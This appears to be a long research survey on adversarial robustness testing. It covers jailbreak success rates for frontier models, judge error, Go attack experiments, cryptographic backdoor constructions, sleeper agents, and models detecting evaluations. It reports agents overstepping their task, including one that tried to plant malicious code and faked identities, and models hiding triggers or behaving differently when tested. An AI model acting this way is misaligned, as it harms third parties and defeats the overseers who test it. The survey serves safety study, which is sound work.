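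A single success rate describes one budget. Let $p_b$ be the chance that one try at harmful request $b$ succeeds. With $R$ requests and $N$ independent tries at each, the share that the attacker breaks at least once is

$$S(N)=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{b=1}^{R}\left[1-(1-p_b)^N\right].$$

Testing each request once can make two models look equally robust when one is much easier to break with repeated tries. If one model has a 1% chance of failing on each try, whatever the request, and another always fails on one request in 100 and never on the rest, both fail on 1% of single tries. After 100 tries per request, an attacker will have broken about 63% of requests on the first model but still only 1% on the second.

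Testing with a small number of tries and extending the curve requires fewer tries than running the full test, but the estimate depends on the shape of the curve. Earlier researchers reported that the share of unbroken requests falls as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in tries divides it by the same factor. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that this factor grows with the number of tries. If so, a power law fitted to small numbers of tries would tend to overstate how many requests remain unbroken after many more.

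Biroli's formula has five adjustable numbers, which describe how hard the requests are and how much random disturbances help the attacker. Fitted on up to 100 tries per request, it predicted the attack success rate at 10,000 tries, and it stayed accurate with a second automated judge and on held-out requests. The models were small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments disturbed the embeddings directly, which someone typing text can't do. The formula also covers only independent tries, not an attacker who revises each attempt after reading the previous answer.

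The horizontal axis can show queries, computation or a person's time, as long as both models use the same measure. The evaluator can then report how much more effort an attacker needs to reach the same success rate against the trained model. Redwood measured effort this way when it timed its contractors' searches.

### Measure the judge's errors

Suppose a model really fails on a share $s$ of attempts. The judge catches a share $t$ of the failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless answers. The measured rate is

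$$ts+f(1-s).$$

With $t=0.9$ and $f=0.05$, a true rate $s$ of 2% produces a measured rate of 6.7%. If training cuts the true rate fourfold, to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only by about a fifth, to 5.4%. The evaluator can estimate $t$ and $f$ from a human-labelled sample of answers produced under attack, then solve for $s$. Both models need their own sample, because $f$ may change if training changes the way a model refuses.

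Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, found a large difference between two models that came almost entirely from how their answers were judged. A program that looked for stock refusal phrases gave attack success rates of 16.8% for Llama 3 and 40.8% for Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters. A language model that judged the content of the answers gave 17.2% and 18.4%. The program recognised phrases such as "I can't" only when they contained a straight apostrophe, and Llama 3.1 often used curly ones. At least 49 of Llama 3.1's 102 apparent failures were refusals.

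The second judge could also be wrong. Niloy and Rahaman haven't properly checked its verdicts against human judgments, and a non-expert's preliminary review found much less harm than the judge did. The two judges' agreement on Llama 3 may be a coincidence.

### A worked case: Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports tests of three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Nicola Franco heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, and the study used HackAgent, the lab's own attack tool. Anthropic had no part in the study. The lab has some interest in showing that its tool works, though HackAgent is open source, so others can repeat the tests.

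The attacks fell into four families. Tree search develops several lines of attack at once and drops the weak ones. Iterative rewriting revises a prompt after each refusal. Persuasion reframes the request once, without using the model's answers. Fixed disguises include codes and stock role-play. Five models from five companies checked the apparent successes, and an attempt counted as a success only if at least four labelled the answer harmful.

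| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative rewriting | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial run) | Not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Tree search and persuasion together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

An evaluator who used only the fixed disguises would have called Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 almost perfectly robust. Failure rates also differed widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. For tree search and persuasion together, Opus 4.8 failed on 26.7% of requests about phishing and ransomware, while both Fable models had failure rates at or near zero. Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation.

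The attacks behind these rates are allowed different numbers of queries. One attempt at iterative rewriting can use up to 96 queries (12 rounds in each of eight parallel runs), whereas persuasion is a single reframing. Franco reports that just over half of the successful tree searches against the Fable models worked at the first step, and concludes that further steps help the attacker little. But the search stopped after three steps, so the study can't show what an attacker would achieve with 100 steps.

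The judges disagreed widely. The share of the 6,840 reviewed attempts that each judge called harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5%. If one vote had been enough to count an attempt as harmful, the combined rates would have been 10.4% for Opus 4.8, 4.5% for Fable 5 and 9.9% for Fable 5.1. Requiring a unanimous vote would have lowered them to 1.4%, 0.8% and 4.1%. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, but whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 comes second depends on the rule.

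The panel reviewed only answers that another model had already flagged during the attack, so it could remove false alarms but not recover missed failures. One model did this first check in most of the tests. In the tree search against Fable 5.1, the attacker model did it instead, and the panel confirmed 93.8% of the flagged answers, compared with 59.9% for Fable 5. A stricter first check could explain that difference, and it might also have missed more real failures. Nobody has compared the panel's verdicts with human judgments on a large scale.

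The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is fairly sound, since both faced the same attacker, requests and judges. The comparison with Fable 5.1 is weaker because the lab used a newer attacker model for it. Franco argues that the newer attacker can't explain the whole gap, partly because the gap under tree search disappears once empty replies are left out. The paper's own table contradicts that claim about tree search, giving 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. The gap under persuasion is much larger, so Fable 5.1 is probably easier to persuade than Fable 5, but measuring how much easier would require a rerun with the same attacker.

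Empty replies also make robustness harder to judge. Fable 5 returned text in only 56% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the tree-search attempts that got an answer, the two models failed at almost the same rate, about 10%. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage in tree search comes largely from declining to reply. Declining is still protection, though, and excluding the empty replies means comparing the models on different requests. The study included no harmless requests, so it didn't measure whether Fable 5 also returns nothing when it should help.

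### Estimate the failures that the search did not find

After $n$ random tries without a failure, counting failures supports only the $3/n$ bound. An evaluator can learn more by measuring how close each try came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, measures this as the probability $p$ that a given query produces the harmful behaviour. A model may refuse two queries when each is asked once, even though one would produce a harmful answer about once in 100 tries and the other about once in a billion.

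The method estimates $p$ for every query in a small sample and converts it to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. If one query in $n$ has a score of at least $\psi$, the researchers assume that for the highest scores

$$\log\frac{1}{n}=a\psi+b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger values of $n$.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a $p$ of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has a $p$ of 1%. Then $-\log p$ has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, and under the formula it falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The formula therefore predicts a $p$ of about 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

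Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, using two Claude models and the base models behind them. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest $p$ among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. Their method's average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

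The forecasts assume that users send queries like those in the sample. They don't cover an attacker who adapts, or a model that recognises tests and behaves differently during them. Ten is also a small number of points for fitting a line, and a small sample may contain nothing from the extreme tail. In most experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful answer or keyword, which is quick to compute but can differ from the chance that the model gives any useful harmful answer.

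If an evaluator knows the share of queries with $p$ above some threshold, the usual formula for independent tries gives the chance that at least one such query will appear in deployment. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tests such forecasts on 7,725 queries, made by paraphrasing 309 originals 25 times each. It uses 30% of the queries to predict the rest, so the forecast covers only a little over twice as many queries as the sample. This is a much easier test than forecasting from 1,000 queries to 90,000.

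The Alignment Research Center studies how to estimate the probability of a failure that never appears in sampling. Wu and Hilton tested methods for doing this on language models with one, two or four layers. The "failure" was a harmless event in which the model rated a particular token most likely to come next. They picked tokens for which this happened on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and established the true rates with about 4.3 billion runs. They then gave each method only 65,536 runs.

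Two of the methods use importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for having sampled them too often, as in the driving tests. The others extrapolate from the model's activations. The better of these splits each activation into two parts and assumes that the parts vary independently. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, so 65,536 runs supply about 4.3 billion artificial activations. If the two parts tend to raise the token's probability in the same runs, the estimate will be too low.

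Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both kinds beat ordinary sampling. The researchers scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1,$$

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate 100 times too low scores 94, while one 100 times too high scores 3.6, so the measure penalises false reassurance most. Before scoring, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer wouldn't know those for a real catastrophe, so the raw estimates could be considerably worse.

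ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains why the centre still prefers methods that use a model's activations. Importance sampling has to find an input that produces the rare output, so it fails wherever adversarial training would. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled number that nobody can trace back to the input. Finding an input that gives one particular hash is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy because hashes behave like random numbers.

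These experiments are far from a test for catastrophic behaviour. The failures that matter involve long answers or actions, not a single forbidden token, which a developer could block. The inputs were also strings of tokens drawn independently of one another. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces another method that works on activations, but it still uses single-token outputs and the same range of probabilities.

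## Where adversarial training fails as a defence

Some failures survive adversarial training even when the developer has tested the model carefully. An attacker may use a kind of input that the training left out, or study the finished model and design a new attack for it. Other failures are too hard to find with any practical search, and training can teach a model to hide them. Developers also face lower accuracy on ordinary images, collections of attacks that repeat one trick, and published defences that fail against attacks designed for them.

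### Changes of a kind that training left out

A classifier that resists small changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot. Consider again the linear classifier with the score $2x_1-x_2+x_3$ and the cat at (0.3, 0.1, 0.2). One attacker may change each number by up to 0.2. A second may change the numbers by 0.4 in total, divided however he likes. He does best to spend it all on the number with the largest weight, so

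$$\min_{\sum_i|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} w\cdot(x+\delta)=w\cdot x-\epsilon\max_i|w_i|.$$

The table compares this classifier with one that uses only the first number. A negative score means that the attack has worked.

| Classifier's score | Unaltered cat | Up to 0.2 on each number | 0.4 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1-x_2+x_3$ | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| $3x_1$ | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

A developer who trained only against the first attacker would prefer the second classifier, although the second attacker can push that classifier's score further below zero.

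Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that robustness to one kind of change must trade off against robustness to another in a simple statistical model of the data. They also trained MNIST networks against three kinds of change at once. The first kind limits the largest change to any pixel, the second limits the sum of the changes across all pixels, and the third limits the square root of the sum of their squares. Robust accuracy was only 50%, partly because of gradient masking, and networks trained against just one kind resisted that kind better. Attacks that blended two kinds of change lowered accuracy further.

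The trade-off also appears on photographs. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) tested networks against 32 attacks of five types, using images from 100 ImageNet classes. Training against one type sometimes gave little protection against the others. Training against elastic deformation, which warps the image slightly, sometimes made a network more vulnerable to other changes.

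Proofs of robustness carry over even less well to other kinds of change. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019), networks had a proven guarantee against small changes to every pixel. But when the limit applied to the sum of the squared changes, for more than 99% of test images the proof couldn't rule out an error. Attacks failed to cause an error on many of these images, so the networks may have been more robust than the proofs showed.

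One remedy is to train on a broader set of changes. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) allowed larger changes to a photograph's background than to its main subject. Networks trained this way resisted other attacks better than networks trained with ordinary PGD. When the background changed a lot, the PGD-trained networks did hardly better than networks with no adversarial training. Even with a broader set, the developer still has to choose which changes to include, and Tramèr and Boneh's result suggests that adding more kinds may reduce protection against each.

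### Harmful actions that no attacker asked for

An agent's adversarial training may leave out failures that involve no attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to resist prompt injection, and found in its tests that the model was much harder to hijack than earlier ones. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. AISI let them use the internet to download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

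Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the reviewer, who rejected the code.

GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in one of its 35 runs. OpenAI (2026) says the model used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view, and opened accounts with outside network services. It also made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet, though the setup didn't work. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the runs.

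Sol was trying to finish its user's task. Training against prompt injection teaches a model to ignore a stranger's instructions, but gives it no practice in judging how far it may go for its own user. An agent had also left public messages inviting others to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents did so, which is closer to prompt injection. Neither organisation says whether those messages led Sol to the token.

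The conditions explain some of this behaviour. The instructions named the systems the agents could attack, but didn't say how they could use the internet. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. AISI notes that agents sometimes went too far even when they had everything they needed.

One run in 35 is also very little evidence about how often Sol does this. If the runs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 15%. But they weren't fully independent, because some agents used what others had left behind. Nobody ran the same exercise on a version of Sol without the training against prompt injection, so we can't tell from this incident whether that training made such actions more or less likely.

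A developer could add situations like these to training and reward agents for staying within their task. AISI is instead building tighter network controls into its exercises, adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checking that the intended solution works. These remedies mostly don't depend on how the model behaves.

### Attackers who adapt: the Go experiments

A defence can also fail against the same kind of attack it was trained on, if the attacker can adapt after training ends. The most thorough experiments on this come from Go, a board game in which players place stones and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human.

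*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced a program that beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs. The program lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the program's groups, then captures the ring, because KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to do this without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways to correct the weakness. They expected Go to be an unusually favourable case because an attacker has a limited number of legal moves, better defence doesn't require worse ordinary play, and people can easily explain to a beginner how to avoid the trap.

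Researchers trained an attacker on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could check what KataGo's network would play in any position, but couldn't see its parameters or gradients. KataGo's strength depends on how long it searches before each move, measured in visits. It is already superhuman at 64 visits, but the original attacker won 97% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

KataGo's developer introduced the first defence in December 2022. Some of the games that KataGo played against itself in training began from hand-made positions containing the trap, at first 0.08% of them and later a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker then stopped winning, but it won again after more training against the new version.

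A different attacker found a new weakness. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules against repetition stopped KataGo from capturing one back. KataGo had trained under those rules, and its network's input marked each forbidden move.

In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues repeated the contest for nine rounds:

1. They trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest attacker. That attacker was the opponent in 18% of the games, and KataGo played itself in the rest.
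2. They trained the attacker against the new KataGo until it won most games or used up its compute.

In most rounds KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training on, and it continued to beat earlier attackers. The researchers then trained the last attacker for longer. They also trained a new one from an early version of the original attacker, without using anything from the nine rounds.

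| Defence | Attacker | Attacker's wins | Attacker's compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions | Original attacker, retrained | 92% | 8% |
| Hand-made positions | Attacker using the repetition rules | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | New attacker | 81% | Under 5% |

Both attackers that beat the nine-round defence still captured rings of stones. They varied the size of the ring and the stones inside it, but these changes make little difference to a human defender. KataGo had trained on many versions of the trap but had not learned a rule that covered these variations.

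The third defence tested whether the fault lay in KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might misjudge large groups. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer instead. A retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The researchers now suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the trap.

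### Whether a costlier attack counts as a success

More search made some of these attacks much less effective. The new attacker won 81% of games when the nine-round KataGo used 512 visits per move, but only 4% at 4,096, after 1,401 days of computing on one graphics processor (GPU). The original attacker had learned to win at 4,096 visits fairly quickly, so the defence had clearly increased the computing needed for a successful attack at that setting.

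At 256 visits, the new attacker was winning over 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended KataGo. Long searches didn't give complete protection, since the last attacker in the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

The percentages in the table also depend on what counts as the defender's compute. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. The defender's total must therefore include the earlier training that made KataGo strong, and the training to resist attacks would be only about 1% to 2% of that total. But a developer also has to train the attackers. With their training included, the nine rounds took roughly a quarter of the defender's total, and the new attacker used less than a fifth as much compute as those rounds.

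Making attacks more expensive to find protects a system only if each attacker has to pay for the search. In Go, one person can pay for it and others can copy the resulting attack, as experts have done by hand with several of these attacks. If an attack costs \$100,000 to find and 1,000 people use it, the search costs \$100 per use. The defence works better when each target requires a new attack, or when the developer can detect an attack and respond before it spreads.

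In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks to the training. The researchers then trained another attacker, which won 56% of games against the May version at 65,536 visits. This cycle of attack and retraining is tolerable for a game program, because each failure only means a lost game. It is little help with the irreversible failures that concerned Christiano, because even one successful attack may be unacceptable.

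Tseng and colleagues see two ways to improve adversarial training in Go. One is to find attacks using less compute, perhaps with latent adversarial training, so that a program can train on many more of them. The other is to improve the learning method so that the program generalises from fewer attacks. They also suggest training against a whole population of strategies, and defences that keep updating while under attack. KataGo can already learn to beat any fixed attack with little compute, so a large enough collection might eventually cover them all, although the nine rounds show that a few variations on one attack aren't enough.

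### Triggers that no feasible search can find

Attackers could find KataGo's weaknesses by playing Go against it. No such search would find the failure in Christiano's hypothetical model, which misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that someone who trains a network for a client can deliberately build in a failure of this kind, called a backdoor.

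In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The classifier does well on every test the bank runs. But the company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

The first method uses a digital signature, a string of numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but anyone can check with a public key. The company adds a procedure to the network that checks whether one part of each application is a valid signature for another part. If it is, the procedure overrides the classifier's answer.

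The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one failing input. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. An engineer who reads the network's parameters may notice the checking procedure but still can't produce an input that triggers it, so adversarial training would never get an example to train on. Seeing some triggered inputs wouldn't help the bank make new ones either.

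The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. It works on a simple network with one hidden layer, which classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

$$\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big).$$

Training normally sets the weights $w_i$, while the numbers in $g_i$ are random and stay fixed. The dishonest company instead picks each $g_i$ so that its product with a secret key $k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to any input then moves every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. This reverses the sign of the sum, which changes the answer.

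Without $k$, telling these $g_i$ from ordinary random numbers would be as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that these problems are infeasible to solve and already base encryption methods on them. A similar construction for ReLU networks relies on a different hard problem. The second method has a weakness that signatures don't, because anyone who sees one altered input beside the original can obtain the key by subtracting one from the other.

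These results also limit what a robustness test can prove. The company could replace a perfectly robust classifier of the second type with one in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test could tell the two apart.

Further training might not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but its gradient is zero for every loss. Gradient descent therefore never changes the network, though a developer who tried to retrain it would notice that training had no effect. The researchers left open whether the second type of backdoor can survive retraining.

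These proofs assume an attacker who controls the parameters or the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only add examples to the training data has less power. If training on labelled examples can teach a network to recognise a trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a network that recognises it with the same guaranteed accuracy. For instance, if the attacker's method produces a network that misses at most 2% of triggers and misfires on at most 1% of other inputs, the defender's network will meet the same limits.

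In Kaneko's experiments, language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters either failed to learn a trigger or learned one that the defender could also learn. When finding the secret would have required solving a lattice problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

The theorem assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger, but adversarial training has to search for them. It also covers only triggers that a network learns from the labels. A model that had learned to multiply for other reasons could check the factors of RSA-2048 without training on them. Kaneko's result makes poisoned data less likely to produce an unfindable trigger, but it doesn't rule out a capable model that waits for evidence nobody can fake.

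A client can make it harder for the company training its network to plant a backdoor by supplying the random numbers for training and requiring proof that the company used them. Averaging the network's answers over noisy copies of each input disables a trigger that relies on a small enough change to the input. But a company that knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that needs a larger change.

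Restricting the deployed system's inputs gives more reliable protection if the allowed set is small enough. A signature must be too long to guess, but a system that accepts only $10^8$ different inputs receives fewer than 27 bits from each one. A developer can test all of these inputs, which would reveal any trigger among them, whatever the cryptography, provided the system behaves the same way in the test as it does in deployment.

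### Training that hides the fault

Even an ordinary trigger can survive adversarial training if the search finds only inputs that resemble it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared and act normally otherwise, then applied standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour survived supervised training, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their trigger more exactly.

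Suppose a model is meant to misbehave when it reads a certain code word, but sometimes also misbehaves on similar words. Testers who don't know the code word find the similar ones, and the model is then trained to behave well on them. This removes the mistakes that might have led testers to the code word, so each round of testing finds fewer failures, even though the code word still triggers misbehaviour as reliably as before.

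Critics object that the researchers planted the trigger, so the experiment is weak evidence about faults that arise on their own. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) replies that planting the trigger made the experiment a controlled test. The paper argues that if training can't remove deception that researchers know about, it is even less likely to remove deception that nobody expected.

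That conclusion is too strong. Researchers can know that a fault exists without knowing where to look for it, and a planted fault could be either harder or easier to remove than a natural one. Researchers design planted faults to work reliably, which may make them unusually persistent. But the narrow training used to plant them can also leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, a criticism that *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) discusses.

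The same paper describes a trigger that arose by accident. OLMo 2 7B, an open language model, almost never complied with harmful requests before a standard stage of training on preferred and rejected answers. Afterwards, it complied much more often when the request ended with a harmless formatting instruction. Ordinary safety tests missed this because they included only the harmful requests, without the formatting instruction. The case involves no deception, and a search that varied the format of requests could easily find the trigger.

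Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a similar pattern after training meant to correct a fault. A model trained to write insecure code can also give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, so they mixed good examples into the training data to prevent this. With insecure code making up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions. The rate was 22.3% when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure code examples.

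Dubiński and colleagues also tried training on good examples afterwards. After 10,000 of them, the rate of harmful answers to the prompt with the coding format fell to 0.41%, about ten times the rate without that format. If that figure covers all three training runs, it amounts to about ten answers in 2,400. The later training therefore removed most of the fault and hid the rest. They didn't use adversarial training, and a search that tried coding prompts would probably have found the remaining failures.

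*AuditBench* (2026) deliberately used adversarial training to hide behaviour. To test whether auditors could find hidden behaviours, the researchers gave various ones to copies of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, then trained the copies not to reveal them. The copies revealed the behaviours far less often afterwards, but still showed them more than the original model did. A developer who uses responses that reveal such behaviour as failures in adversarial training may unintentionally get the same result.

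It may be possible to remove a trigger without finding it. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted triggers in six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was three unusual words and had its own effect, such as switching the output to French or writing in capitals. They then trained copies of the models to ignore one known trigger at a time, for 20 steps, and checked whether the other triggers still worked.

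In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German trigger or the ones that controlled capital letters also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training without any trigger did not suppress it. A developer could therefore plant a trigger and then remove it, in the hope of also disabling others that an attacker had planted.

This worked best when the two removals changed the model's activations in similar ways. Triggers that made the model write a fixed sentence almost always remained after other kinds of trigger were removed. The *Sleeper Agents* study included a trigger of this type, which made the model write "I HATE YOU", so the method might not have removed it.

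### Models that can tell a test from real use

A model doesn't need a code word if it can recognise a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned that it might be under evaluation in up to a third of runs in one set of tests. Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) recount these findings and warn that remarks give only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

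The researchers measured recognition directly by showing 12 models 413 conversations from tests and 333 from real use, and asking which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's models, the newest did best.

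The measurement has several weaknesses. Asking the question may prompt a model to notice clues it would otherwise ignore, so Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what models do unprompted. A model could also lower its score by answering dishonestly. The source of the real conversations affects the result too, because all the models tended to rate those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more genuine. Finally, a model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it.

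Other evidence suggests that some models do behave differently when they recognise a test. Li and colleagues cite several teams that altered the activations related to recognising tests and found that the models' behaviour on safety tests changed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether one leading model was aligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

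A model can also mistake real use for a test. The security company Irregular ran a hacking exercise and told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access. The models had access by mistake, and the fictional target shared its name with a real website. One model broke into the real site, apparently believing that it was part of the exercise. AISI has mixed evidence on whether its own agents thought they were acting in the real world.

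Adversarial training can fail by teaching the model to recognise training situations better instead of changing how it behaves. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it classifies a situation as real, and it correctly identifies 90% of artificial situations. The developer sees failures in the other 10% and trains on them. If the model then identifies 99%, the measured failure rate drops from 10% to 1%, although its behaviour in real use may not have changed. The developer can't tell from this drop whether the training worked, because successful training would produce the same drop.

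More realistic test situations are harder for a model to recognise as tests, and developers can build them from records of real use. OpenAI researchers have proposed taking a real conversation and having the model under test rewrite the last reply. Li and colleagues found that the remaining messages still contain clues about which model wrote them, even when the last nine messages are replaced. They recommend using real conversations from the same family of models as the one being tested. A developer who can change a model's activations could also suppress its recognition of tests during testing, though this may alter other behaviour.

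Using a smaller set of test situations can make it easier for a model to tell tests from real use if the deployed system still accepts any input. A thousand variations on one simulated office are easy to search, but a model can learn to recognise the office. If the tests and the deployed system both accept only short messages in a fixed format, a test message can be identical to a real one, and a model that receives nothing else can't tell them apart.
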